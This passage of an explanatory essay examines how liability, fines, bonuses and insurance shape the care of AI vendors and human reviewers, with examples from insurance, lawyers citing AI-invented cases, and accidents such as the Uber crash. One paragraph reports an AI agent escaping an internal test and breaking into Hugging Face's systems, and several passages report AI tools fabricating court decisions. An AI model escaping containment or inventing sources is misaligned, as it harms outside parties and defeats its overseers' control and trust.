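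Suppose a vendor supplies the insurer's model for 10% of the yearly savings, and the contract ends after the first bad year. The vendor can offer either of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | 80% chance of saving $1 million | 95% chance of saving $1 million |
| Bad year | 20% chance of losing $1 million | 5% chance of losing $30 million |
| Insurer's average result per year | Gain of $600,000 | Loss of $550,000 |
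| Good years expected before a bad one | 4 | 19 |
| Vendor's expected total fees | $400,000 | $1.9 million |
| Chance of ten good years in a row | 11% | 60% |

The vendor earns almost five times as much from the model that ruins its customer. The last row shows why past performance does not reveal this. After ten years, model B will probably have a perfect record and model A almost certainly won't, so an insurer that chose by track record would tend to choose B. Taleb and Sandis calculate that when losses follow the "eighty-twenty" pattern, more than 90% of observations look better than the true average.

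Success makes this worse if it brings more business. In one of their calculations, with a 90% chance of a good period, letting the stakes grow by about 35% per period multiplies the agent's expected pay by roughly eighty. They point to IndyMac, an American firm whose risks kept growing while it had no losses, until it failed in the subprime crisis.

The argument applies to rare, large losses. The invented model's 100 wrong recommendations a month are neither rare nor large, and the insurer could estimate their number by having someone properly check a few hundred claims. A fault that makes the insurer deny a whole class of valid claims for years, until a court orders repayment, is much closer to model B.

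If the vendor also had to pay 10% of any loss, it would average a profit of $60,000 a year on model A and a loss of $55,000 a year on model B, so it would offer A. Taleb and Sandis call such exposure necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A vendor that sincerely misjudged model B would still sell it. Taleb and Sandis cite research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk. Exposure should eventually remove such people, but the vendor of model B can expect 19 good years first.

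### Too little to lose

Sharing losses also assumes that the vendor can pay. Its share of a $30 million loss is $3 million, but if it owns only $500,000, it can lose no more than that. Model B then looks better to the vendor again, because it brings in an average of $70,000 a year, compared with $60,000 from model A.

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. The threat of liability therefore deters it less. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too many risks and too few precautions.

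How much this weakens the incentive depends on the legal rule. Suppose a precaution that costs $1,000 would cut the chance of a $100,000 harm from 5% to 3%. It prevents $2,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, the precaution saves the person with $30,000 only an expected $600, so he won't take it. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he failed to take proper care. If the precaution counts as proper care, taking it saves him an expected $1,500, so he takes it. Shavell shows that the negligence rule preserves the incentive better for this reason, though people with few enough assets neglect precautions under either rule.

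AI companies can be judgment-proof, meaning that damages awarded against them can't be collected. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem acute among providers of AI legal services, many of which are young companies with limited funds, and notes that they often also limit their liability by contract. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* warns that some potential AI harms are so large that nobody could enforce a judgment after them.

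A start-up can close rather than pay a fine, which gives the exposure account one of its better arguments for including people in the decision chain. A reviewer with no savings can still lose her licence or go to prison, and either threat may be a stronger deterrent than a fine on the start-up. But personal penalties could also deter the start-up's founders, who made the choices that mattered.

### Liability after harm or regulation before it

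The law can control a risk by exposing people to lawsuits or by having a regulator set safety requirements in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two methods on four factors.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to private parties, so it does well when they know more about the risk than the regulator does. It does badly when they could not pay for the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit. Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts have work to do only after harm occurs, while a regulator must also supervise people who never hurt anyone. The three main parties in the insurance example come out differently:

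| | Reviewer | Insurer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Sees single claims, knows little about the model | Sees complaints, appeals and payments across all claims | Knows how the model works, but less about how insurers use it |
| Ability to pay | Very low | High for ordinary claims | Varies, low for many start-ups |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High, as claimants rarely learn her name | Moderate, as many claimants give up | High, as claimants may not know whose model it was |
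| Administrative cost of liability | High, since each error needs tracing to a person | Lower, since one case can cover many claimants | High, since proving a fault takes technical evidence |

The insurer is the natural target for liability. The developer looks more suitable for regulation, particularly if many insurers use its model, because one inspection could then protect all their customers. The reviewer is a poor target in every respect. Suing her would make sense only if it caused her to check more carefully. In a model by the economists De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), liability for those who operate AI systems can likewise be desirable only if it induces them to monitor the systems.

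In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulators know too little to set the right precautions, and injurers who may escape suit or be unable to pay take too few.

The developers of the most advanced AI systems know the most about them, which would ordinarily favour liability. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability after harm inadequate and "in certain respects perverse" as the sole means of governing these developers, because society relies so heavily on them to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate those risks properly.

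DeBardeleben accepts that the firm should be liable, but adds that liability has to lead to controls that are in place before the system acts. He discusses a July 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No human directed each one, and nobody could have taken responsibility for them individually. Exposure to consequences might have improved the earlier decisions by people at OpenAI to tell the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduce its refusals and rely on containment that failed.

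### Compulsory insurance

The usual answer to the judgment-proof problem is insurance, but people who can't pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium covers losses he would never have paid. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory.

According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory liability insurance tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them when insurers can't. An insurer could check whether the vendor tests its model on unusual claims, and set the premium accordingly. It would have much more trouble checking whether a reviewer is paying attention. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead may exclude small companies whose work is worth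 the risk.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains how insurers can act as private regulators by leaving customers with part of each loss, pricing each customer's risk separately, monitoring conduct and refusing to cover the careless. These efforts reduce harm only if they outweigh moral hazard, the loss of caution from knowing that someone else will pay. For the leading AI developers, Trout favours a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer or a mutual that the developers own together. The mandate would forbid each developer to insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund the research.

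Wider liability can also raise costs for the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase what they pay to insure against injury, and would leave them worse off if the gain in safety were worth less than that increase.

### Consequences that come late or never

Suppose the insurer wrongly denies a $5,000 claim, and one claimant in ten successfully challenges such a denial. If the insurer then has to pay only what it owed, a wrong denial costs it $500 on average, compared with $5,000 for paying the claim. The two would cost the same only if the insurer had to pay $50,000 each time it lost. Courts can in principle raise damages for wrongdoers who often escape liability, but more defendants would be unable to pay a tenfold penalty.

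It is also hard to identify who should be held responsible. Marwala imagines a harmful decision after which the developer blames the institution that used the model, the institution blames the vendor, the manager blames the algorithm and the vendor blames the training data. Delay makes this harder because the reviewer may have changed jobs by the time a pattern of wrong denials emerges. Taleb and Sandis count reputation as a form of exposure, but concede that it fails for officials who cause delayed harm that nobody can trace to them.

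Better records make mistakes easier to trace. But *Who Can Say No?* warns that if an objection is recorded only after the decision, the record shows that someone heard it without showing that it could have changed anything. Where exposure cannot be enforced, Taleb and Sandis would limit the damage that errors can do. The insurer could bar its model from denying expensive treatment, which would protect patients even if nobody traced a mistake.

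### Defensive decisions

A person who fears consequences may protect herself instead of the person the decision affects. If an insurer's auditors look for overpayments, a claims reviewer may be held responsible for wrongly paying a claim, while a wrong denial goes unnoticed unless the claimant appeals. Overruling the model also puts her own judgement on record, whereas if she agrees with it, she can say that she followed the system. Greater exposure to consequences may therefore make her more inclined to agree with the model.

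The best evidence on defensive practice comes from medicine. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease and found that laws directly limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9%, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber later studied active-duty members of the American military, who could not sue over negligent treatment at military hospitals. This immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, again with no measurable harm to patients. Both results confirm that liability changes what professionals do, but they also count against the exposure account, because much of the extra effort seems to have protected the doctors and done little for the patients.

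Liability can make companies defensive too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* argues that it often discourages useful innovation, partly because courts judge conduct against industry custom, which penalises anyone who tries something new.

One reply is to define adequate care in advance, so that people who take it have nothing to fear. Haykel describes a version in which companies would receive immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The insurer could likewise penalise its reviewer for failing to open the medical file or record a reason, rather than for every decision that turns out badly. That would weaken her motive to follow the model just to avoid blame, provided she had time to do both. It could also teach her to tick boxes. Trout reports that critics have seen insurers encourage this among their own policyholders.

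## How penalties and rewards change a reviewer's effort

How hard a reviewer checks a decision depends on what she stands to lose, how much effort checking takes, and how often checking changes the outcome. Checking rarely changes the outcome when the model is accurate.

### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who sees the AI's answer to a case and either accepts it or works the case out herself. Her choice depends on five quantities:

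- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer to this case is right.
- P_H is the probability that she would be right if she worked it out herself.
- γ (gamma) is what she gains if the final decision is right.
- β (beta) is what she loses if it is wrong.
- λ (lambda) is what the work costs her in time and effort.

Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β to her on average. Working the case out is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, since the effort costs her the same whether or not she gets it right. Each expression contains a −β, which cancels when she compares them. Dividing the rest by γ + β gives the rule that she accepts the AI's answer when

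P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Without the last term, she would accept the AI's answer whenever it was at least as likely to be right as her own, which is what an employer interested only in accuracy would want. The cost of effort lowers this threshold. Suppose she would be right 92% of the time and the effort costs her 1. If γ + β is 10, she accepts any answer with at least an 82% chance of being right. If the AI's answer has an 85% chance, doing the work herself would add seven percentage points, which are worth only 0.7 to her, so she accepts the answer. If γ + β is 100, the threshold rises to 91% and the same seven points are worth 7, so she does the work.

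Higher stakes therefore reduce over-reliance, as the exposure account predicts, but they move the threshold towards 92% and never past it. If the AI has a 95% chance of being right, accepting its answer is both easier and safer for the reviewer, and a million-dollar penalty would strengthen her reason to accept. The invented insurer's model is right on 99% of claims. Penalties can make this reviewer work out only the few claims on which the model is less reliable than she is, and only if she can identify them.

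The reward and the penalty matter only as a sum, so adding 90 to either has the same effect. Real people may fear a loss more than they value an equal gain, but the rule doesn't require the reviewer to have something to lose. The insurer could also lower λ by making her work easier, such as by showing her the relevant page of the medical file. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling γ + β.

The rule assumes that she knows how accurate she is, and people often don't. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the rule predicts, but also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Suppose the reviewer is right 92% of the time but believes it is 97%. Her threshold is 87% at low stakes and 96% at high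 stakes. If an answer has a 94% chance of being right, she correctly accepts it at low stakes. At high stakes, the greater exposure makes her work harder and do worse, because she replaces the answer with her own less reliable judgement.

Extra effort may not help much if the reviewer combines the evidence badly. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and others. The AI alone beat about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did no better on average than those who could not, partly because they treated its prediction as separate evidence when it came from information they had already looked at.

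### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, for a reviewer who works out a case herself and gets it right. A bonus of λ/P_H, about 1.09 in the example, exactly offsets the cost of effort, so she accepts the AI's answer only when it is at least as likely to be right as she is. A bonus of 3, with γ + β at 10, raises her threshold for accepting the AI's answer above 100%, so she would reject the answer even if she knew it was right.

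To test such bonuses, the researchers recruited 180 people online and gave each five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. The AI suggested one of 16 labels for each photograph and indicated its confidence. Participants could accept the label or go to another screen and choose one themselves. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum payout of £1.80.

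| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p for choosing it oneself | 3p, plus 6p for choosing it oneself when the AI was unsure |
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer alone, then entered the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
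| Average number of photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus got people to stop accepting the AI's answer, but it made them slightly less accurate. Many went to the second screen and entered the label they had just seen, which earned the bonus without any thinking. The 45% probably overstates how often this happened, because someone who labeled a photograph independently and agreed with the AI would look the same in the data. But participants also wrote that they did it for the money. An insurer that rewarded its reviewer for opening medical files could expect the reviewer to open many of them without reading them.

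The targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven points on the photographs where people had most to contribute, but by only one point overall. Participants also found the work more mentally demanding and completed less of it. The experiment shows that people respond to the details of a pay scheme. It is weaker evidence about the effects of fear, since participants were earning small sums and nobody risked a job or a licence.

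### Why care costs more as the AI improves

If an employer pays for correct decisions, a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as one who checks, and the difference shrinks as the AI improves. The employer must therefore pay more to keep someone checking a more reliable AI, a result that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting a better system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had earlier found, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, that an employer who wants effort from a person may invest less in the AI's reliability.

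*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she catches an error with probability q(e). The final decision is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so she never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. At half effort, for example, she catches half of the errors. Suppose the insurer pays her a reward R for every correct decision. Her expected payoff per claim is

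R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate pR and her cost at the rate e. She stops increasing her effort when the two rates are equal, at e = pR. To get half effort, the insurer must offer R = 5 when the AI is wrong one time in ten, R = 50 when it is wrong one time in a hundred, and R = 500 when it is wrong one time in a thousand. If R is in dollars, half effort costs her the equivalent of 12.5 cents a claim, but in the last case the insurer pays her nearly $500 a claim. Almost all of that money is for answers the AI got right by itself. Each error she corrects costs the insurer about $95 in the first case and about $1 million in the last.

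Yin and colleagues show that this holds beyond the example. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. They call this incentive collapse. Their second theorem covers any payment that depends only on which decisions were correct, including random spot checks, accuracy targets and comparisons with other reviewers. The expected payment must then be at least μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)), where μ converts money into its value to the reviewer. If she is indifferent to risk, this minimum only triples as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, instead of growing a hundredfold, but it still has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

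The proof of the second theorem requires a single pay rule to work no matter how accurate the AI becomes. A firm that changes its rule as the AI improves can do much better for a while. If the insurer somehow learned of every wrong decision, it could pay the reviewer $50 for each error below the 100 a month that the model makes alone. At half effort, the reviewer would leave 50 errors and earn $2,500 a month. For the same effort, the flat reward of $50 per correct decision would cost the insurer almost $500,000. Paying for each error below the model's average stops working once errors are so rare that the monthly count depends more on luck than on the reviewer's care. If the model made one error a month on average, a reviewer who did nothing would still have a perfect month more than a third of the time.

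The decline in effort may be too sudden for the insurer to predict. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a person's effort drops abruptly when the AI's reliability passes a certain point.

Firms may also give up on careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only slightly easier. The firm in their model cannot fine its workers, so it encourages care by paying a wage only when the work turns out well. To get careful work, that wage must be at least the extra effort of care, valued in money, divided by the chance that careless work fails. Suppose the worker values the effort of careful work at 5 and of careless work at 3, and careless work fails 10% of the time. The wage must be at least 20. If AI reduces the two values to 4.5 and 1, the wage must be at least 35, although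 both kinds of work have become easier. The firm may then replace a well-paid job that requires care with a badly paid one that doesn't, even when the first creates more value in total. The insurer, for example, might hire a low-paid reviewer to sign off on decisions without checking them carefully.

### Fines instead of rewards

Yin and colleagues assume that payments are never negative, so their theorems don't cover fines. The calculation below extends their simple case to fines and is not a published result.

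Suppose the insurer pays the reviewer a salary and fines her an amount F for every error she misses. She now wants to keep the expected fine plus the cost of her effort as low as possible:

F × p(1 − e) + e²/2

More effort reduces the expected fine at the rate pF and raises the reviewer's cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = pF. The fine has to be as large as the reward was, but she pays it only when she misses an error.

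| AI's error rate (p) | Reward or fine needed for half effort | Average reward paid per claim | Average fine paid per claim | Errors missed per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5 | $4.75 | $0.25 | 500 |
| 0.01 | $50 | $49.75 | $0.25 | 50 |
| 0.001 | $500 | $499.75 | $0.25 | 5 |

The average fine stays at 25 cents a claim however good the AI becomes. This is probably the best theoretical argument for exposure to consequences, since the threat of a loss can sustain effort that would be far too expensive to sustain with rewards for accuracy. A fine also makes the reviewer bear part of a loss she would otherwise ignore. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the same mismatch, in which a worker weighs her own success against her effort while the institution bears a separate loss from errors.

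The fine needed to keep a reviewer at half effort grows without limit as the model's errors become rarer. If the model made one error in a million claims, the fine for missing one would have to be $500,000, and a reviewer at half effort would face it about once in 17 years. A reviewer with only $20,000 to lose could not pay most of that, so the insurer could no longer get half effort from them once the model made fewer than one error in 40,000 claims.

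Most people would also dislike the gamble, even if they could pay. Fear might make the reviewer check harder, in which case a smaller fine would be enough. But she would want a higher salary to accept a small chance of ruin that reasonable care couldn't remove, or she would take another job. The reviewers who stayed might be those who worried least.

The fines would have to be even larger if some missed errors never came to light, as with damages for wrong denials. In the model, the reviewer never overturns a correct recommendation, but a real reviewer could avoid fines by rejecting anything doubtful. Real fines would therefore have to cover wrongly overturned recommendations too.

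### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose to solve the problem with sentinel tasks, which are test cases with a known AI error, placed among the real ones. Companies that pay people to label data already plant questions with known answers, but a reviewer who copies the AI will pass any that the AI gets right. The same reviewer will fail a sentinel task, because the AI's answer to it is always wrong.

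Suppose a share ρ (rho) of the cases are sentinels and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each one she corrects. If she is indifferent to risk, her expected bonus is ρb × e per case, and in the simple model she chooses effort e = ρb. This does not depend on the AI's own error rate, so her effort stays the same however good the AI becomes. If the insurer makes one claim in 20 a sentinel and pays $10 for each one she corrects, she works at half effort. Of the 500 sentinels she handles each month, she corrects 250 and earns $2,500 in bonuses.

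With sentinels, she would also see about 600 errors a month, or one every 16 minutes, instead of 100, which should help her stay vigilant. The insurer could then directly measure how many errors she catches.

A $10 fine for each missed sentinel would produce the same effort as the bonus, and the reviewer could afford it. The fines would be frequent and easy to trace, unlike the rare and ruinous ones above. But they would depend on her test results and not on what happens to a claimant, so her exposure to consequences would be rather artificial.

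To run this scheme, the organisation must know the right answers to the sentinels, which is easy for a misread broken wrist but may be impossible for a disputed exclusion. It must also be able to alter the AI's output or have a stock of past AI errors that people have corrected. If it uses live claims, it must intercept any planted recommendations the reviewer approves, or it will deny valid claims. Checking 500 sentinels would take about eight of her 160 hours each month.

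She must also be unable to recognise the sentinels. Yin and colleagues therefore prefer real past errors to altered outputs, which may look odd. If she can sometimes guess which claims are sentinels, the scheme is weaker but still works, because her effort on an ordinary claim depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. If she can always tell, she has no incentive to check the ordinary claims. Real past errors also have a drawback that the model leaves out, because they test her only on mistakes somebody has already caught. She could become very good at finding misread forms and still miss a new kind of fault.

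Yin and colleagues tested the method on survey and protein data, where it reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives with budgets roughly 70 to 80% smaller. But the workers were simulated and behaved as the theory predicts. In a further test, the simulated workers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly to money as the employer expected, and the method still kept them working. The tests did not measure how human reviewers would react to an employer that regularly tries to trick them.

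### Expecting to explain oneself

Exposure to consequences need not involve money. In the 1990s, psychologists began using flight simulators to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Skitka's report for NASA describes an experiment on this bias in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an automated aid that was right 94% of the time. The researchers told the students with the aid that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Six times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and these students followed it an average of 3.9 times.

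The same research group had proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). In the best-known test of it, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the exposure account even for very mild consequences, because the participants faced questions about their conduct rather than fines.

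Professionals responded differently in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Trying to make airline pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already answer for their decisions every working day. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

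These results are old, and the machines were much simpler than today's AI. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the 2000 study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation. Holstein, Agarwal and their colleagues have run newer experiments on pay, confidence and effort, but these don't show how reviewers of modern AI behave when they expect to have to explain themselves.

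### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. AI systems sometimes invent court decisions, and a lawyer who cites one in a filing may face a fine, suspension or public embarrassment. She has far more control than the insurer's reviewer, since she decides what to file and can look up a citation in minutes. Her name is on the document, and her opponent has a strong reason to check it. If exposure to consequences makes any reviewers check carefully, it should make lawyers do so.

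The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on them and their firm.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, has since tracked such decisions around the world. His database held about 712 at the end of 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported, and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the American entries that involved a lawyer:

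| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Penalties grew over the same period. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest in an American case involving a lawyer is about $110,000, in an Oregon case with 23 invented citations. Rodriguez (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, reviews sanctions under Rule 11, the federal rule on what a lawyer vouches for by signing a filing. She finds the sanctions inconsistent and concludes that they have failed to deter lawyers from citing fake authorities.

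The figures alone cannot establish that. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the database's count cannot be turned into a rate. Lawyers' entries grew about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If AI-assisted filings grew twentyfold over the same period, the share in which a court noticed invented citations fell. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes, which raises the count even if lawyers are behaving no worse. The database includes warnings as well as sanctions, and most of the American entries concern people who represented themselves and have no law licence to lose. At the current pace, lawyers' entries will slightly more than double from 2025 to 2026, which is much slower growth than the year before and is compatible with some deterrence. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal to make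 courts report AI-related sanctions centrally, which would improve the count but would not show how many filings were prepared with AI.

The count shows that exposure has not been enough to eliminate an error that is easy to catch. The contracting paradox explains this poorly, because these errors are not rare. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI tools built for legal research hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time. But a lawyer's effort depends on how often she believes the AI is wrong. If she thinks it never invents cases, even a huge fine gives her no reason to check. Scott Schlegel, a judge who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told AFP that too many lawyers still don't understand the technology's limits. Publicised sanctions may therefore help as much by informing lawyers about those limits as by frightening them.

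The typical penalty is also modest. Vaquill found a dollar amount in only 158 of 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. A $3,000 fine alone justifies the hour only if skipping the check carries at least a 10% chance of the fine. The risk to her reputation and her client's case gives her more reason to check, but she may escape punishment even if false citations are discovered. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that merely reminded a lawyer who had submitted false citations to "exercise care and diligence", though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

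Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who admit the mistake promptly. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Such leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, which protects the court and the other side. But it also reduces the penalty that anyone who plans to apologise can expect for failing to check.

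Even effective sanctions might improve only the part of the work that others can easily verify. A lawyer can confirm that every cited case exists without reading any of them. Steptoe reports that a panel of the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, anticipated this when it wrote that a competent and diligent attorney "must also read and reason". Misreading a real case is harder to prove than inventing one, so a lawyer who responds only to the threat of sanctions has less reason to avoid misreading.

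Some courts have begun to penalise the organisation as well as the person who signed the filing. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court in Cook County, Illinois, found 14 misrepresented legal propositions in one brief and ordered the lawyer to pay $10,000 and her firm $49,500. The firm can pay more easily than the lawyer, and it can require a second person to check citations before filing. It could also plant a few false citations in its drafts to test whether reviewers catch them.

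## People who bear the cost without having control

A lawyer who cites an invented case could have looked it up, so a fine seems fair. Other people take the blame for system failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist M.C. Elish (2019) calls these people moral crumple zones, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

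Many people usually share control of an automated system, including designers, managers, regulators and an operator. When the system fails, the operator is the last person to have touched it and often the only one people see. She has usually made some mistake, which is easier to explain in a headline than a badly designed control panel is. Once people accept her mistake as the explanation, they have less reason to examine what the others decided months or years earlier.

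### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, so water drained away from the core. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium melted.

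Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission recognised these problems and recommended better control rooms, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

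In the second case, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and the plane was high enough for that. But neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not on this plane.

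Elish connects the blame that followed to aviation rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So if an autopilot gives that time but hands over a plane in a state its pilots can't manage, only the pilots have failed under these rules.

She does not argue that these operators were blameless, and she does not specify how little control is too little. She says the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, so a reader could accept all her facts and still think the pilots deserved much of the blame. Her cases are better evidence that explanations stop too early than that the wrong people were blamed. She also writes about public perceptions in America, not legal liability, though she thinks those perceptions can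 influence who is held liable.

### Accident or design

Elish writes that a person may become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". Her two main cases mostly support the accidental explanation. Reporters needed a quick explanation, the operators had made visible mistakes, and the certification rules had no category for a failure between pilot and machine. She does not show that anyone gave the operators their roles so that they would take the blame.

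Intention is harder to establish because the same arrangement can serve two purposes. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automated lane change by using the indicator. This could be a sensible safety check, since the driver can look over her shoulder, but it also makes each lane change her decision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told drivers that they could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not abdicate responsibility.

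One test of the invented insurer's motives is whether it would keep its reviewer if courts ruled that her signature gave it no protection. It would if it employs her to catch errors, but not if it employs her only for that protection. The motive also affects the remedy, because better investigations may be enough to correct an accidental pattern of blame, but an insurer that profits from blaming its reviewer will go on doing so until the profit disappears.

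Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician had typed commands in a rapid and incorrect sequence, so the press could easily have blamed human error, but it blamed the computer. Elish gives two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The machine's display had also indicated that no dose was delivered, so the technician could not have known otherwise. An insurer's wrong denials also tend to emerge slowly, which might protect the reviewer from the initial blame, but the insurer still holds records with her name on them.

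### The Uber safety driver

On 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as safety driver. She was on the loop, meaning that the car drove itself unless she intervened.

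According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly classified her or predicted that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had turned off the automatic emergency brakes and relied on Vasquez instead. Fortune (2019) reports that it did so to prevent the car from behaving erratically. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

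A year later, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. In November 2019, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

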